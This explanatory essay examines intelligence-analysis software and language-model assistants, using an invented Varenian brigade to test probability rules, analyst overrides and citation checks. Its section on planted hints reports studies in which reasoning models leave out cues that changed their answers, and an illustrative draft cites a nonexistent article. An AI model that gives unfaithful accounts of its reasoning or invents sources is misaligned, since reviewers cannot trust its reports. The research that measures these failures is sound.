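Suppose the recruited source in Varenia works in the brigade's pay office and sees leave orders, so his competence is "very likely". His past reports have been true, but his handlers pay him for each one, so the analyst rates his veracity only "more than likely". Nobody has tested his accuracy. The lower of the two ratings is "more than likely", but the pattern caps their combined rating at "likely", so the credibility of his report about the cancelled leave is "likely".

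### The Varenian brigade as a network

The hypothesis is that the Second Armored Brigade will move to the border by the end of June. The competing hypotheses are that it will join the summer exercise or stay in its depot, and each would have its own network. The argument in favor follows the deployment rule described earlier, so three things must all be true: the brigade is able to move, it has prepared to move, and the commanders have a reason to send it to the border. The table adds two invented items of evidence to the photograph and the source's report, and all the ratings are invented too.

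| Evidence | What it bears on | Credibility | Relevance | Inferential force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of forty flatcars | Brigade is preparing to move | almost certain | more than likely | more than likely |
| Source's report of cancelled leave | Brigade is preparing to move | likely | very likely | likely |
| Defense minister's published threat to reinforce the border | Commanders have a reason | certain | very likely | very likely |
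| Newspaper notice of an open day at the depot on 28 June | Brigade will not move to the border | very likely | barely likely | barely likely |

Two items suggest that the brigade is preparing to move. The assistant uses the stronger one, so it rates preparation as "more than likely". The minister's threat makes it "very likely" that the brigade has a reason to move. The analyst has no evidence on whether the brigade is able to move, but assumes that it is "very likely" able to because it went by rail last year. The lowest of the three values is "more than likely".

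The analyst also assigns a relevance to the argument as a whole, judging it "very likely" that the brigade will move to the border in time if all three parts are true. The force of the favoring argument is the lower of "very likely" and "more than likely", which is "more than likely". The open day counts against the move with a force of "barely likely".

The last step is to balance the two sides. The papers on TIACRITIS and its successors give examples of this step but no formula. In the 2013 paper, "almost certain" for a hypothesis and "likely" against it give "very likely". A diagram in *Instructing a Cognitive Agent to Perform Sensemaking in Intelligence, Surveillance and Reconnaissance*, by Tecuci, Marcu and colleagues, shows two more cases: "almost certain" for and "barely likely" against give "very likely", and "very likely" for and "likely" against give "likely". For more on the probability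 system, that paper refers readers to *Intelligence Analysis as Discovery of Evidence, Hypotheses, and Arguments*, the 2016 textbook that introduced Disciple-CD.

In all three cases, if each scale is numbered upward from zero, the result is the favoring number minus the disfavoring one. The 2013 scale had five levels, so "likely" is 1 on that scale and 2 on the later one. This rule is a guess, since other rules would fit three cases equally well. For Varenia, 3 minus 1 is 2, so under this rule the brigade's move is "likely", or 55 to 70 percent.

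A reviewer would want to know the real rule. If the rule is subtraction, it treats all steps on the scale as equal, although "barely likely" covers five percentage points and "very likely" covers fifteen.

### What the minimum and maximum leave out

The minimum can make a long argument look much stronger than it is. Suppose the three parts of the Varenian argument each have a probability of 75 percent. The rule gives 75 percent for all three together. If the parts are independent, the correct figure is 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75, or about 42 percent. On the assistants' scale, 75 percent is "more than likely" and 42 percent is "lacking support".

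The parts of a real argument are seldom independent. Commanders who have a reason to move a brigade are more likely to prepare it, which pushes the true figure above 42 percent. The figure cannot exceed the minimum of the three probabilities, 75 percent, because three things cannot all be true more often than the least likely of them. The minimum is correct only if the least likely part never occurs without the other two. The lowest possible figure is 25 percent, when the parts tend to exclude one another.

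The rule also lets an analyst add a fourth requirement at 75 percent, and then a fifth, without changing the result, although each one gives the forecast another way to fail. This matters in an example from the 2013 paper, where a source code-named Wallflower reports to a case officer, who records the report. A translator translates the recording, and a reports officer edits the translation and sends it on. TIACRITIS takes the minimum over the source and these four steps. If each of the five is 90 percent reliable, the minimum is 90 percent, but the chance that nothing went wrong is only 59 percent if the errors are independent.

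The maximum has the opposite fault, since it does not account for corroboration. Suppose the brigade is as likely to move as not before any evidence arrives, and two independent items would each raise the probability to 65 percent on their own. Under Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating a probability on new evidence, each item multiplies the odds by 0.65/0.35, or about 1.86. Two items together multiply them by about 3.45, which raises the probability to 78 percent, and ten such items would raise it above 99 percent. The maximum would be 65 percent in both cases.

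In the Varenia network, the analyst could spend a week testing the source's accuracy and raise his credibility to "more than likely". The source's report would then be as strong as the photograph, but the conclusion would not change.

Taking the maximum avoids double counting when evidence is not independent. If two agencies report the same photograph, the result is the same as for one report. Bayes' rule would count the photograph twice unless the analyst specified that the reports overlapped. Taking the maximum treats all supporting evidence as completely overlapping. This is safe, but it wastes the extra support from separate sources that an agency has paid for.

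Using the minimum for a single item of evidence has a less obvious weakness, which is that it ignores the chance that the hypothesis is true even if the evidence is false. The brigade may be about to move even if the source invented the cancelled leave. Suppose that a report has a credibility of 60 percent and a relevance of 90 percent, and that the hypothesis would have a 50 percent chance of being true if the report were false. The probability of the hypothesis is then 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 74 percent, but the minimum gives 60 percent. If that 50 percent chance were 10 percent, the correct answer would be 58 percent. The assistants don't collect this number, so they give 60 percent in both cases.

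Some of these errors raise the conclusion and others lower it. They may offset one another in a particular network, but a reviewer has no reason to expect them to cancel.

### The developers' defense

The George Mason researchers chose these rules deliberately. They argue that evidence is always incomplete, often fits more than one hypothesis, can be ambiguous, usually points in several directions, and comes from sources of varying credibility. In their view, no single theory of probability handles all five problems well. The Bayesian approach has trouble with ambiguous evidence. Fuzzy logic, which uses graded categories such as "likely", is better suited to imprecision but does not account for how much evidence is missing. The Baconian approach, developed by the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen, does account for this, by considering how many relevant questions remain unanswered. The assistants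 combine ideas from the Baconian and fuzzy approaches, which share the minimum and maximum rules.

They also defend the rules as simple, since a reviewer can check a minimum by eye but few could check a Bayesian calculation over thirty items of evidence. A full Bayesian treatment also needs numbers that nobody has. Ten yes-or-no items can occur in 1,024 combinations, and an analyst who assumed nothing about independence would need a probability for each combination under each hypothesis. The 2013 paper adds that courts have used verbal standards such as "beyond reasonable doubt" for centuries, and that attempts to put numbers on them have failed.

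The diagram does help analysts notice missing evidence. If the network for Varenia had nothing under "reason to move", they could see the gap in the diagram but not in a single probability. Tecuci and colleagues conclude that an analyst should judge both the probability of a hypothesis and the confidence in that probability, much as the official standards require. But the fact that no theory handles everything doesn't show that minimum and maximum are the right rules for this job. A developer could keep the diagram and calculate the probabilities differently. Monash University's BARD system, for instance, combines causal diagrams with Bayesian calculation.

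If "more than likely" is only a grade of support, it need not be multiplied as a probability would be. In 2013 the developers said that users of TIACRITIS "never assess any numerical probabilities". Co-Arg's scale, however, defines "more than likely" as 70 to 80 percent, and Boicu and colleagues call the scale a refinement of the official one. A policymaker who reads "70 to 80 percent" will expect the event to happen about three times in four, so the ordinary laws of probability apply to the scale.

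Despite Co-Arg's simplicity, Boicu and colleagues call it a significant challenge to teach volunteers in a couple of hours to be willing and able to solve complex problems with it.

### Everything below fifty percent

The assistants' scale is finer than the official one at the top and much coarser at the bottom.

| Assistants' term | Range | Nearest official terms |
|---|---|---|
| lacking support | 0–50% | almost no chance, very unlikely, unlikely, lower half of roughly even chance |
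| barely likely | 50–55% | upper half of roughly even chance |
| likely | 55–70% | lower part of likely |
| more than likely | 70–80% | upper part of likely |
| very likely | 80–95% | very likely |
| almost certain | 95–99% | almost certain |
| certain | 100% | none |

Splitting the broad official "likely" in two is useful, but using a single category for everything below 50 percent makes the scale much less useful for warning. A policymaker might ignore a 3 percent chance that Varenia will attack but evacuate an embassy if the chance were 40 percent, and the scale labels both "lacking support".

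The lowest level, "no support", also fails to distinguish ignorance from disbelief. The 2013 paper says the term means that the evidence does not support the hypothesis, and notes that this could change if new evidence appears. A hypothesis nobody has investigated therefore gets the same label as one that ten good sources contradict. Readers could see the difference in the diagram, but not in a sentence copied into a report.

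An analyst can partly get around this by testing the opposite hypothesis. If it is "very likely" that the brigade will not move to the border, the chance that it will is 5 to 20 percent, which is "very unlikely" on the official scale. This works only if the analyst builds a second network for the opposite hypothesis and its figures behave like ordinary probabilities.

### What a reviewer gains from the diagram

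Even if the arithmetic is flawed, a reviewer can use the diagram to find the exact point of disagreement. Two analysts who disagree about Varenia may find that they differ only on whether the flatcars are for the brigade. If a source turns out to be a liar, the analyst lowers the source's credibility and the software recalculates every hypothesis that relied on him. The 2013 paper gives the example of Curveball, an informant whose claims some analysts kept believing after others had discredited them. After a failure, the saved network also shows what the analyst believed at the time, which people remember poorly once they know the outcome.

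Cogent also checks for some signs of bias. In the cesium case, it warned a user whose arguments and evidence all favored theft that he might be looking only for confirmation. It also warns when an analyst may have settled for the first adequate hypothesis or overlooked how incomplete the evidence is. These warnings depend on the structure of the network, so an analyst could presumably remove the one about confirmation by adding a single weak item against theft.

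Tecuci and colleagues also suggest changing assumptions to see how the main judgment responds. If small changes move it a lot, the analyst should have less confidence in it. This is sensible, but taking the minimum can make the test misleading. For example, the assumption that the Varenian brigade is able to move could drop from "very likely" to "more than likely" without changing the conclusion, because it would still be no weaker than the weakest part. The conclusion would look robust even though the argument had become worse. A reviewer should therefore test the weakest parts first, and should not take a stable conclusion as proof that the other assumptions are harmless.

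Policymakers usually read prose rather than the argument network. Cogent generates a structured report, which the analyst may edit to make it clearer and more persuasive. Links in the report lead back to parts of the argument and the evidence, so a reviewer can check whether the edited sentences still match the network. Editing for persuasion is an ordinary part of an analyst's job, but it can overstate a conclusion, for example by changing "likely" to "will".

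### Does structure make analysts more accurate?

Advocates of structured methods often assume that analysts reach better conclusions when they lay out their reasoning. The most direct tests of this with intelligence analysts examined an older pen-and-paper technique, Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), which the CIA analyst Richards Heuer developed. The analyst lists hypotheses across the top of a table and evidence down the side, then rates how consistent each item is with each hypothesis, from −2 to 2. Only the negative ratings count toward the score, so a hypothesis with four ratings of 2 and one of −2 ranks below a hypothesis with one rating of 1, three of 0 and one of −1, even though the evidence for the first is much stronger.

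Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy*, tested ACH on 50 British intelligence analysts, who had 14 months of experience on average. Half had just taken a course in ACH and had to use it, while the others had not yet taken the course and could work as they liked. The analysts judged which of four tribes a detained man belonged to. They knew how large each tribe was and how common 12 characteristics were in each, such as being employed or speaking a certain language. Treating the characteristics as independent within each tribe, the researchers could use Bayes' rule to calculate the correct probabilities for the four tribes, which were 8, 15, 46 and 31 percent.

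Analysts who used ACH missed the right answers by 26 percentage points on average, while analysts who didn't use it missed by 21. That gap could easily be due to chance in a group of this size, but it gives no sign that ACH helped. The four probabilities, which should have added up to 100 percent, added up to 177 on average with ACH and 154 without it. ACH also made no clear difference to how well analysts ranked the tribes.

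ACH did make analysts much better at one part of the task, rating how informative each characteristic was. Their ratings had an average correlation of 0.68 with the correct values, against 0.17 for analysts who didn't use it. But among ACH users, those who rated the evidence better were hardly more accurate about the tribes. This should worry anyone who builds argument networks, because a person can judge each piece of evidence well and still lose the benefit when combining the pieces.

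*The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) further analysed the same experiment to see how the 50 analysts had used the information. Those with ACH were less likely to take account of each tribe's size, according to a summary in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020). This helps to explain the first result, but it is not a second trial.

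Real intelligence does not come as exact percentages from a source who cannot lie, so Karvetski and Mandel ran an experiment with vaguer evidence. They asked 227 Canadian graduates, who were not analysts, whether graffiti in six cases was by a gang member or a street artist. The evidence used words such as "likely" and came from informants of varying reliability. There were no correct answers, so the researchers tested whether each person's judgments were consistent with one another and with that person's own reading of the evidence. ACH gave no advantage on any of several tests, and its users tended to treat evidence that favored neither side as if it favored one.

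The earlier studies they review are no more encouraging. In one experiment, ACH users treated two perfectly correlated clues as independent evidence, the kind of double counting that the maximum rule prevents. A small 2008 study found that ACH reduced confirmation bias in non-analysts but not in analysts.

Simple statistical methods did better. Mandel and colleagues adjusted each analyst's four probabilities by the smallest amount that made them add up to 100 percent, which cut the average error by 35 percent. Averaging the adjusted answers of all 50 analysts brought the total reduction to 61 percent. Part of this reduction came from smoothing out extreme answers, since averaging improved random numbers to a similar degree. But averaging also helped put the tribes in the right order, which it did not do for random numbers.

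These trials are only indirect evidence about Cogent and Co-Arg. ACH has no sub-hypotheses and does not calculate credibility and relevance separately, and the 2013 paper criticizes it for judging hypotheses without building an argument. Argument networks might therefore succeed where ACH failed. The trials do show that a method can look rigorous and be officially endorsed for years without improving the answers.

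### The CREATE program

IARPA started a program called Crowdsourcing Evidence, Argumentation, Thinking and Evaluation (CREATE) in January 2017 to test newer methods, and planned to run it for four and a half years. It funded four university teams. One built Co-Arg, Monash built BARD, and the University of Melbourne built SWARM, a platform on which large groups write and discuss arguments together. Syracuse University compared existing structured techniques in a system called TRACE. Two control systems used ordinary Google documents, one for individuals and one for teams. Good Judgment Inc., a forecasting company, and the Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins University ran the evaluation.

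The problems were fictional but resembled intelligence questions, such as which missile system one country was selling to another. Co-Arg users spent about 40 percent of their time working as a team to propose hypotheses, vote on the wording and rate the credibility of the evidence. Each user then built an argument network and wrote a report alone, so one team could produce as many answers as it had members.

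Boicu and colleagues describe this design without reporting scores, and scores would be hard to interpret because volunteers chose which system to use for each problem. If people who enjoy diagrams chose Co-Arg, a good result might be due to the people and not the software. Random assignment, as in the British trial, avoids this problem.

The other difficulty is that only one of the evaluators' four criteria covered whether a report's answer was right. That criterion included both the report's hypotheses and the accuracy of its solution. The other three were the structure of its argument, its treatment of sources, and its identification of assumptions and missing information. Co-Arg prompts its users to supply the material for these three, so a Co-Arg report could earn a high score for showing its reasoning well even if it named the wrong missile.

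## Can the reasons and citations of a language model be checked?

A rule-based assistant such as Cogent calculates its result using the same argument it shows on the screen. If the network for Varenia shows the software taking the lower of two ratings, that is how it reached its result. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it states what produced the output, so Cogent's explanations are faithful by design.

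A faithful explanation can still rest on a false premise. If the recruited source made up the claim about cancelled leave, the network will show the reviewer how that claim helped raise the conclusion to "likely", but the reviewer will need other information to discover that it is false.

A language model produces its reasons in the same way as its conclusion. It calculates each piece of text from all the text before it, and no step looks up what caused an earlier result. Training favors text that resembles a good explanation, so a model can cite flatcars in a forecast about tanks whether or not the flatcars affected the forecast. Suppose an analyst types, "I'm fairly sure Varenia will march. How likely is it?" The model's draft puts the likelihood at 70 percent and cites the satellite photograph, but the same model would have given 45 percent in reply to a neutral question. Every sentence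 in the draft could be true, and the reviewer would still be misled about why the model gave 70 percent.

### Planting a hint

Many recent models, known as reasoning models, write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. The answer depends partly on that reasoning, because the model calculates it from the text before it. But the written reasoning can leave out something that affected the answer.

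Researchers test for such omissions by asking a model the same multiple-choice question twice, once on its own and once with a hint, such as a remark that a professor favors answer B. If the answer switches to B, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, ran a version of this test in 2025. When the hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it about 25 percent of the time, and that of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, about 39 percent.

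Those figures are low, but *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mention such cues significantly more often than other models, even after allowing for false positives. *Lie to Me* (2026) covers a wider range of models and five kinds of hint. The average rate of mentioning the hint ranged from 39.8 percent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 74.6 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

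DeepSeek-R1 scored 66.6 percent in the 2026 test, far above Anthropic's figure. The result evidently depends on who decides what counts as a mention, which in *Lie to Me* was another language model. It also depends heavily on the kind of hint. Qwen3.5-27B acknowledged only 24.2 percent of the hints that appealed to its tendency to agree with the user, but 96.4 percent of those that showed how its answer would be graded. An agency therefore can't apply a single published faithfulness score for a model to its own work.

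Models were least likely to acknowledge hints that created pressure to be consistent, doing so 34.2 percent of the time on average. They most often acknowledged hints that were explicit and hard to explain away, such as improperly obtained answers. The low rate for consistency hints should concern intelligence analysts, whose files are full of earlier judgments. If last month's assessment of Varenia is among the documents, it may lower the new figure without appearing in the reasoning.

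These tests measure one planted influence at a time, on questions with known answers. An analyst doesn't know which influences to look for, and a draft that mentions one of them may omit others. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports unfaithful reasoning in ordinary use, where nobody has planted an influence.

So a reviewer should not treat a model's reasons as a record of how it reached 70 percent, but can still assess them as arguments. If the cited evidence is real and justifies 70 percent, the judgment is defensible even if something else produced it, which makes the citations much more important.

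### Checking a paragraph claim by claim

A cited source may not exist, or it may exist but not support the sentence that cites it. Even if every citation is sound, the draft may leave out a report that would have changed the conclusion.

Suppose that an assistant produces this paragraph:

> Forty flatcars for the Second Armored Brigade's tanks arrived at its depot on 3 June. The brigade has cancelled all leave from 10 June. The army last cancelled leave just before it sent troops to the border in 2019. No exercise is planned for this June. The brigade will probably move to the border by the end of the month.

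The first four sentences each have a citation. The reviewer opens the documents and compares them with the text.

| Claim | Cited source | What the reviewer finds |
|---|---|---|
| Flatcars for the brigade's tanks arrived on 3 June | Satellite photograph | Forty flatcars stood beside the depot that day. The photograph does not show when they arrived or whose they are. |
| The brigade has cancelled all leave | Recruited source's report | The source reported only that officers have lost their leave. |
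| The army cancelled leave before the 2019 deployment | Newspaper article from 2019 | The newspaper never published such an article. |
| No exercise is planned for June | Defense ministry calendar | The calendar is genuine, but it is last year's. |
| The brigade will probably move | None | This is a judgment, so the reviewer has to check the argument for it. |

One source does not exist, one is real but irrelevant, and two support only part of what the draft attributes to them. The calendar error is the most damaging, because the summer exercise is the main innocent explanation for both the flatcars and the cancelled leave. The reviewer can correct "all leave" to "officers' leave" in a few seconds, but without the right calendar the final sentence has very little support.

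The table doesn't show what evidence the draft left out. To look for it, the reviewer has to search the files without using the draft as a guide, and might find the newspaper notice of an open day at the depot on 28 June. This search is the slowest part of the check, and the reviewer can never be certain that it is complete.

### Turning the checks into a score

If an assistant writes fifty drafts a day, nobody can spend an hour checking every paragraph. *On the Evaluation of Machine-Generated Reports* (Mayfield, McNamee and colleagues, 2024) proposed a method called ARGUE that turns such checks into scores. People first list the questions that a good report should answer, with acceptable answers and the documents that contain them. Each question with its answers is called a nugget. An assessor then answers up to eight yes-or-no questions about each sentence of the report, such as whether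 it has a citation and whether the cited document supports it.

The answers lead to a reward, a penalty or no effect. A sentence earns a reward if its citation supports it and it answers one of the listed questions. If the document does not support the sentence, the report loses credit. A well-cited sentence on something outside the list has no effect, because the list is only one person's opinion of what matters. The method produces two main scores:

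sentence precision = correctly cited sentences / sentences that count

nugget recall = listed questions answered correctly / all listed questions

Mayfield and colleagues give the example of a reporter who wants to know when *Avatar* and *Avengers: Endgame* were each the highest-grossing film, and what the studios did to bring audiences back. The machine-generated report has sixteen sentences. Eleven don't count toward its precision score, and the other five all have good citations, so it scores 100 percent. But it answers only three of the five listed questions, leaving out when *Avatar* first took the record and when it regained it, both of which the reporter had asked for. A reviewer who checked only the citations would have missed these omissions.

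ARGUE assumes that the documents are true, so a report based on a planted newspaper story would score as well as one based on an accurate story. It also cannot grade claims that go beyond what the documents explicitly state, so it could grade the first four sentences about Varenia but not the one a policymaker cares about. Mayfield and colleagues accept that ARGUE is better suited to reports that inform an analyst than to reports that offer new analysis.

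In *Auto-ARGUE*, Walden, Mason and colleagues (2025) used a language model, Llama-3.3 70B, to make most of the yes-or-no judgments. They compared its scores with those of human assessors on 51 sets of reports from a 2024 competition, each covering the same 21 topics. The model and the assessors broadly agreed on which systems were better, especially on sentence precision. People still had to write the nuggets, so *DoGMaTiQ* (2026) describes the approach as only partially automated.

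### How well do report-writing systems cite?

A larger test followed at the 2025 Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), an annual evaluation of search technology. *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues, 2026) describes thirteen teams' systems for searching about four million news articles in Arabic, Chinese, English and Russian. Most teams entered systems that write reports with citations. Human assessors graded the short reports, which were limited to 2,000 characters.

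Almost all the citations led to real documents, except those of one team. Its reports cited three different documents on average, but fewer than two of them were in the collection. Software can prevent this by rejecting any citation that doesn't match a stored document.

Support was much worse, and in the best system only 64 percent of sentences were fully supported by every document they cited. This test is strict, because a sentence fails if it is only partly supported or if it needs two documents together to support it. An administrative error also left about a third of the 25,032 judgments undone, and the language model used to fill them in proved strict, so the real figure may be somewhat higher. Even so, it is hard to agree with Lawrie and colleagues that accurate citation is quickly becoming a solved problem for systems with reasonable checks.

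The systems were weakest on completeness. The best one covered about 23 percent of the nuggets, and most did worse. This is partly because the reports were short and partly because a nugget counted only if the sentence containing it was properly supported, so poor citations lowered this score too. A year earlier, one system working from Chinese documents showed the same gap, with support for 84 percent of its sentences but answers to only 33 percent of the listed questions (*Overview of the TREC 2024 NeuCLIR Track*, 2025).

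The 2025 test also produced less favorable results for Auto-ARGUE. Its ranking of the systems had a Kendall's tau correlation of 0.622 with the human ranking, which means it reversed the human order for roughly one pair of systems in five. It also graded far more leniently than people did, rating 96 percent of one system's sentences as supported, compared with 56 percent in the human scores. On individual topics, its support scores had a correlation of only 0.44 with the human ones. An agency could use such a tool to compare products, but a reviewer shouldn't approve a draft because an automated grader passed it.

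An automated grader may also become less reliable once developers build systems around it. *Insider Knowledge* (Dietz, 2026) describes an earlier case involving UMBRELA, a language model that judges whether documents are relevant to a search. Its rankings of search systems had matched human rankings closely, with a correlation of 0.89. This correlation fell to 0.63 when the tested systems included language-model judges of their own, and to 0.38 among the top ten systems.

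News reports are only a stand-in for intelligence work, where there is much less evidence on errors. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 74 studies of AI for analyzing open sources and investigating cyberattacks. More than twenty named hallucination as a concern, but only one measured how often a complete open-source intelligence system hallucinated. It reported a rate of 4 percent, under favorable conditions that others cannot reproduce. The reviewers chose the studies partly by expert judgment, so they may have missed some, but a field that took the problem seriously would have produced more than one measurement.

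Palmieri and colleagues also compare two tests of cybersecurity knowledge. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-4o scored 91 percent and human experts averaged 72 percent. In another study, models had to sort raw reports, investigate and write up the results as analysts do, and none produced acceptable work on complex descriptions of attackers. Today's models are stronger than GPT-4o, but the contrast is a good reason to test an assistant on drafts rather than multiple-choice questions. The review found that researchers had tested AI agents only where nobody was trying to deceive them, which an intelligence agency can't expect.

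### Letting a formula reach the conclusion

A developer can avoid the problem of unfaithful reasons with a hybrid system, in which the language model proposes arguments for and against a claim and a fixed formula computes the conclusion from them. The user can then dispute an argument and see how the conclusion changes, much as with an argument network.

Gorur, Rago and Toni (2026), in *Retrieval- and Argumentation-Enhanced Multi-Agent LLMs for Judgmental Forecasting*, use a formula called DF-QuAD. The claim and each argument start with a score between 0 and 1. The formula first combines the arguments on each side:

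combined strength = 1 − (1 − first score) × (1 − second score) × …

It then moves the claim up or down from its starting score, depending on which side is stronger:

if support is stronger: result = start + (1 − start) × (support − attack)

if attack is stronger: result = start − start × (attack − support)

Suppose the claim that the Varenian brigade will move starts with a score of 0.5. The model generates two supporting arguments, the flatcars at 0.6 and the cancelled leave at 0.5, and one opposing argument, that the summer exercise explains both, at 0.7. The combined support is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, so the claim's final score is 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.7) = 0.55.

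The analyst now finds this year's calendar, which puts the exercise in August. She adds this as an attack on the exercise argument and scores it at 0.9. The exercise argument's score drops from 0.7 to 0.7 − 0.7 × 0.9, or 0.07, and the claim's score rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.07), or about 0.87. A reviewer can see that the calendar raised the claim's score by more than 0.3, and knows which document to check first.

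Unlike the minimum and maximum rules in Cogent, this formula gives credit for additional evidence, but it also gives credit for repetition. If the model proposes the flatcar argument twice in different words, the original result rises from 0.55 to 0.61. Ten weak arguments that would each raise the claim only from 0.5 to 0.6 would together raise it to about 0.95, and a language model can easily write ten such arguments. Gorur and colleagues combine arguments from several models and merge those with similar meanings, which should help, but two differently worded arguments may still depend on the same photograph.

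The starting scores can also be hard to check. A reviewer can inspect the whole formula, but if a language model assigned the exercise argument its 0.7, the reviewer is back to asking a model for its reasons. The result also looks like a probability but was not derived as one, and the formula does not ensure that claims it scores at 0.87 come true 87 percent of the time.

*Towards Neurosymbolic Argumentative Agents*, by Panisson and Trajano, keeps the reasoning in explicit rules and uses the language model mainly as a translator. One of its argument patterns supports a claim on the grounds that the speaker's job puts them in a position to know. The system accepts such an argument only if the answer to each of the pattern's critical questions is yes, including whether the speaker is reliable. For Varenia, it would have to establish that the pay clerk is reliable before accepting his report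 about leave. The language model can also fill in premises that a human author left unstated, and a reviewer should check those carefully, because the author may never have held them. In *ARGORA* (2026), several lines of argument feed into a report, and every figure in the report is computed from stored data with a defined formula, without further calls to the model.

### Do hybrids forecast well?

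Gorur and colleagues tested their approach on 2,923 question-and-answer pairs from the forecasting site Good Judgment Open and 388 questions from another site, Metaculus. They used six fairly small models, including Llama-3 8B and GPT-4o-mini, whose training data ended before the events being forecast. Some versions relied only on what the model had learned in training, and others also received up to five article summaries from the *New York Times* or the *Guardian*.

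News usually improved accuracy on Metaculus, most of all for Mistral, which rose from 61 to 79 percent correct. Results on Good Judgment Open were erratic. Summaries from the *New York Times* raised Llama-3 from 63 to 75 percent when the claim's starting score was set to 0.5, but lowered it from 75 to 50 percent when the model estimated that score itself. Combining two models sometimes beat both of them, but one pairing of Mixtral and Llama-3 scored 43 percent, compared with 56 and 63 percent alone.

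The researchers conclude that combining different models and news sources can improve accuracy, which is fair if it means only that improvement is possible. Their main tables compare the hybrids only with one another, so they don't show whether the arguments and the formula beat asking the same model for a forecast. The summaries could date from any time before a question closed, and forecasting shortly before then is easier than forecasting weeks ahead. The study scores answers only as right or wrong, so a forecast of 55 percent counts as much as one of 95 percent. The method lets users contest the argument, but there is little evidence so far that it improves the forecasts.

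### When the same question gets different answers

A rule-based assistant always gives the same answer to the same inputs. A language model usually picks each piece of text partly at random, so two drafts on Varenia from the same documents may differ in their figures, reasons and citations. In a hybrid system, the formula is fixed but the proposed arguments can change.

Suppose a reviewer runs the same question ten times and gets likelihoods between 58 and 82 percent, with an average of 70 and a standard deviation of 8 points. On the official scale, most of these are "likely" and the highest is "very likely". The documents are the same in every run, so the spread comes from the software. A figure from a single run should not go to a policymaker as if the evidence alone had determined it.

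Close agreement between runs is much weaker evidence. All ten drafts come from the same model and the same documents, so they can share a mistake, such as assuming that the flatcars are for the brigade. Ten clean runs also don't rule out an occasional failure. If the model invents a source in 10 percent of its drafts, there is a 35 percent chance that none of the ten will contain one.

The reviewer should compare the reasons as well as the figures. If the figure stays near 70 percent while the main reason changes from the flatcars to the minister's speech to the cancelled leave, those reasons probably didn't determine the figure.

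A reviewer can also use repeated runs to test a stated reason. If the draft gives the cancelled leave as a reason, the reviewer can remove the source's report, run the question another ten times and compare the averages. With a standard deviation of 8 points, the difference between two averages of ten runs has a standard error of about 3.6 points, so a change of less than about 7 could easily be chance. A clear drop would show that the report mattered. If the figure stays the same, the report may have played no part, or the flatcars may have been enough without it. The reviewer can distinguish these two cases by removing the photograph too.

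## How can an analyst accept, revise or reject a machine's argument?

An analyst who disagrees with a machine's draft can override it by changing or rejecting any part of the argument or the conclusion. If she corrects a source's credibility, the correction affects everything that depends on that source. Changing only the final likelihood leaves the faulty argument uncorrected.

### Seven places to intervene

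Suppose an assistant has built the Varenian argument network described earlier, including its ratings, and rates a move to the border by the end of June "likely". The results below use the subtraction rule to weigh the two sides, which is only a guess at how these assistants weigh them.

The analyst starts by checking the question. A brigade can move to a border without attacking, and the policymaker may need to know whether it will attack. If the analyst changed the question, the credibility ratings would still hold, but she would have to rate the relevance of every item again and have the assistant recalculate the whole network. She would also record both wordings, so that nobody later mistakes the new figure for a change of mind about the old question. In this case the policymaker confirms that the question should be about the move.

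The draft compares three hypotheses: the brigade goes to the border, joins the summer exercise or stays in its depot. The analyst adds a fourth, that the flatcars will take the tanks to a factory for repair. The assistant must build a network for it and reassess the existing evidence, because flatcars fit a trip to the factory just as well. An assistant that calculates the probability of each hypothesis separately could rate both the border and the factory "likely", although two mutually exclusive outcomes cannot both be above 50 percent. The analyst therefore has to compare all four results herself. The factory turns out to be closed until August, so the new hypothesis is rated "lacking support". She keeps it in the record because a reviewer will probably think of it too.

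Next she opens the recruited source's original report. The draft treats him as having seen the leave orders, but he only heard about them from a colleague. She lowers his credibility from "likely" to "barely likely", and the inferential force of his report falls to the same level. The conclusion stays the same because the photograph more strongly supports the same sub-hypothesis, that the brigade is preparing to move. She records the lower rating anyway, since other assessments may rely on him.

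The analyst leaves the photograph's credibility unchanged because nobody doubts that forty flatcars stood beside the depot. She lowers its relevance from "more than likely" to "barely likely" because older photographs show that the railway stores empty flatcars on that siding most summers. Both items that support preparation are now weak, so the conclusion falls to "lacking support". If she had not changed the source's rating, the conclusion would have fallen only to "barely likely".

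The draft also assumes that the brigade is "very likely" able to move, because it went by rail last year. The brigade has since received heavier tanks, and nobody has checked whether a railway bridge on the route can carry them. She lowers the assumption to "more than likely". The result stays the same because preparation is still the weakest part, but she notes that the bridge's load limit would show whether the tanks can cross.

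Then she looks for a missing argument. The draft has nothing about the border itself, and she finds an army tender for fuel and meals for 3,000 soldiers at an empty barracks there, starting on 20 June. She rates its credibility "very likely" and its relevance "more than likely". That restores preparation to "more than likely" and the conclusion to "likely". A reviewer who compared only the first and last conclusions would miss that the argument now relies on the barracks tender instead of the flatcars.

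Finally, she could override the conclusion directly. After ten years of watching this army, she might think "very likely" is right. Her override would change nothing beneath the conclusion, so the argument would still support only "likely". She should try to identify what she knows that the network lacks and add it as evidence. If she can't, the assessment should give the calculated result next to hers and label hers as a personal judgment. Experienced people are sometimes right for reasons they can't put into words, but a reviewer can't check those reasons.

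She can intervene at the same points in a language model's draft, but a change in one place may not carry through to the rest. If she corrects the sentence about the flatcars by hand, the 70 percent figure further down does not change. If she asks the model to revise the draft, it may also rewrite sentences she has already checked. Before approving the new version, she needs a comparison that marks every changed sentence.

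### What-if analysis

What-if analysis is the test that Tecuci and colleagues suggest, in which the analyst changes an assumption to see how the conclusion responds. The bridge is the obvious one to try. With everything else as she left it, the results are:

| Brigade is able to move | Brigade will move to the border |
|---|---|
| almost certain | likely |
| very likely | likely |
| more than likely (her rating) | likely |
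| likely | barely likely |
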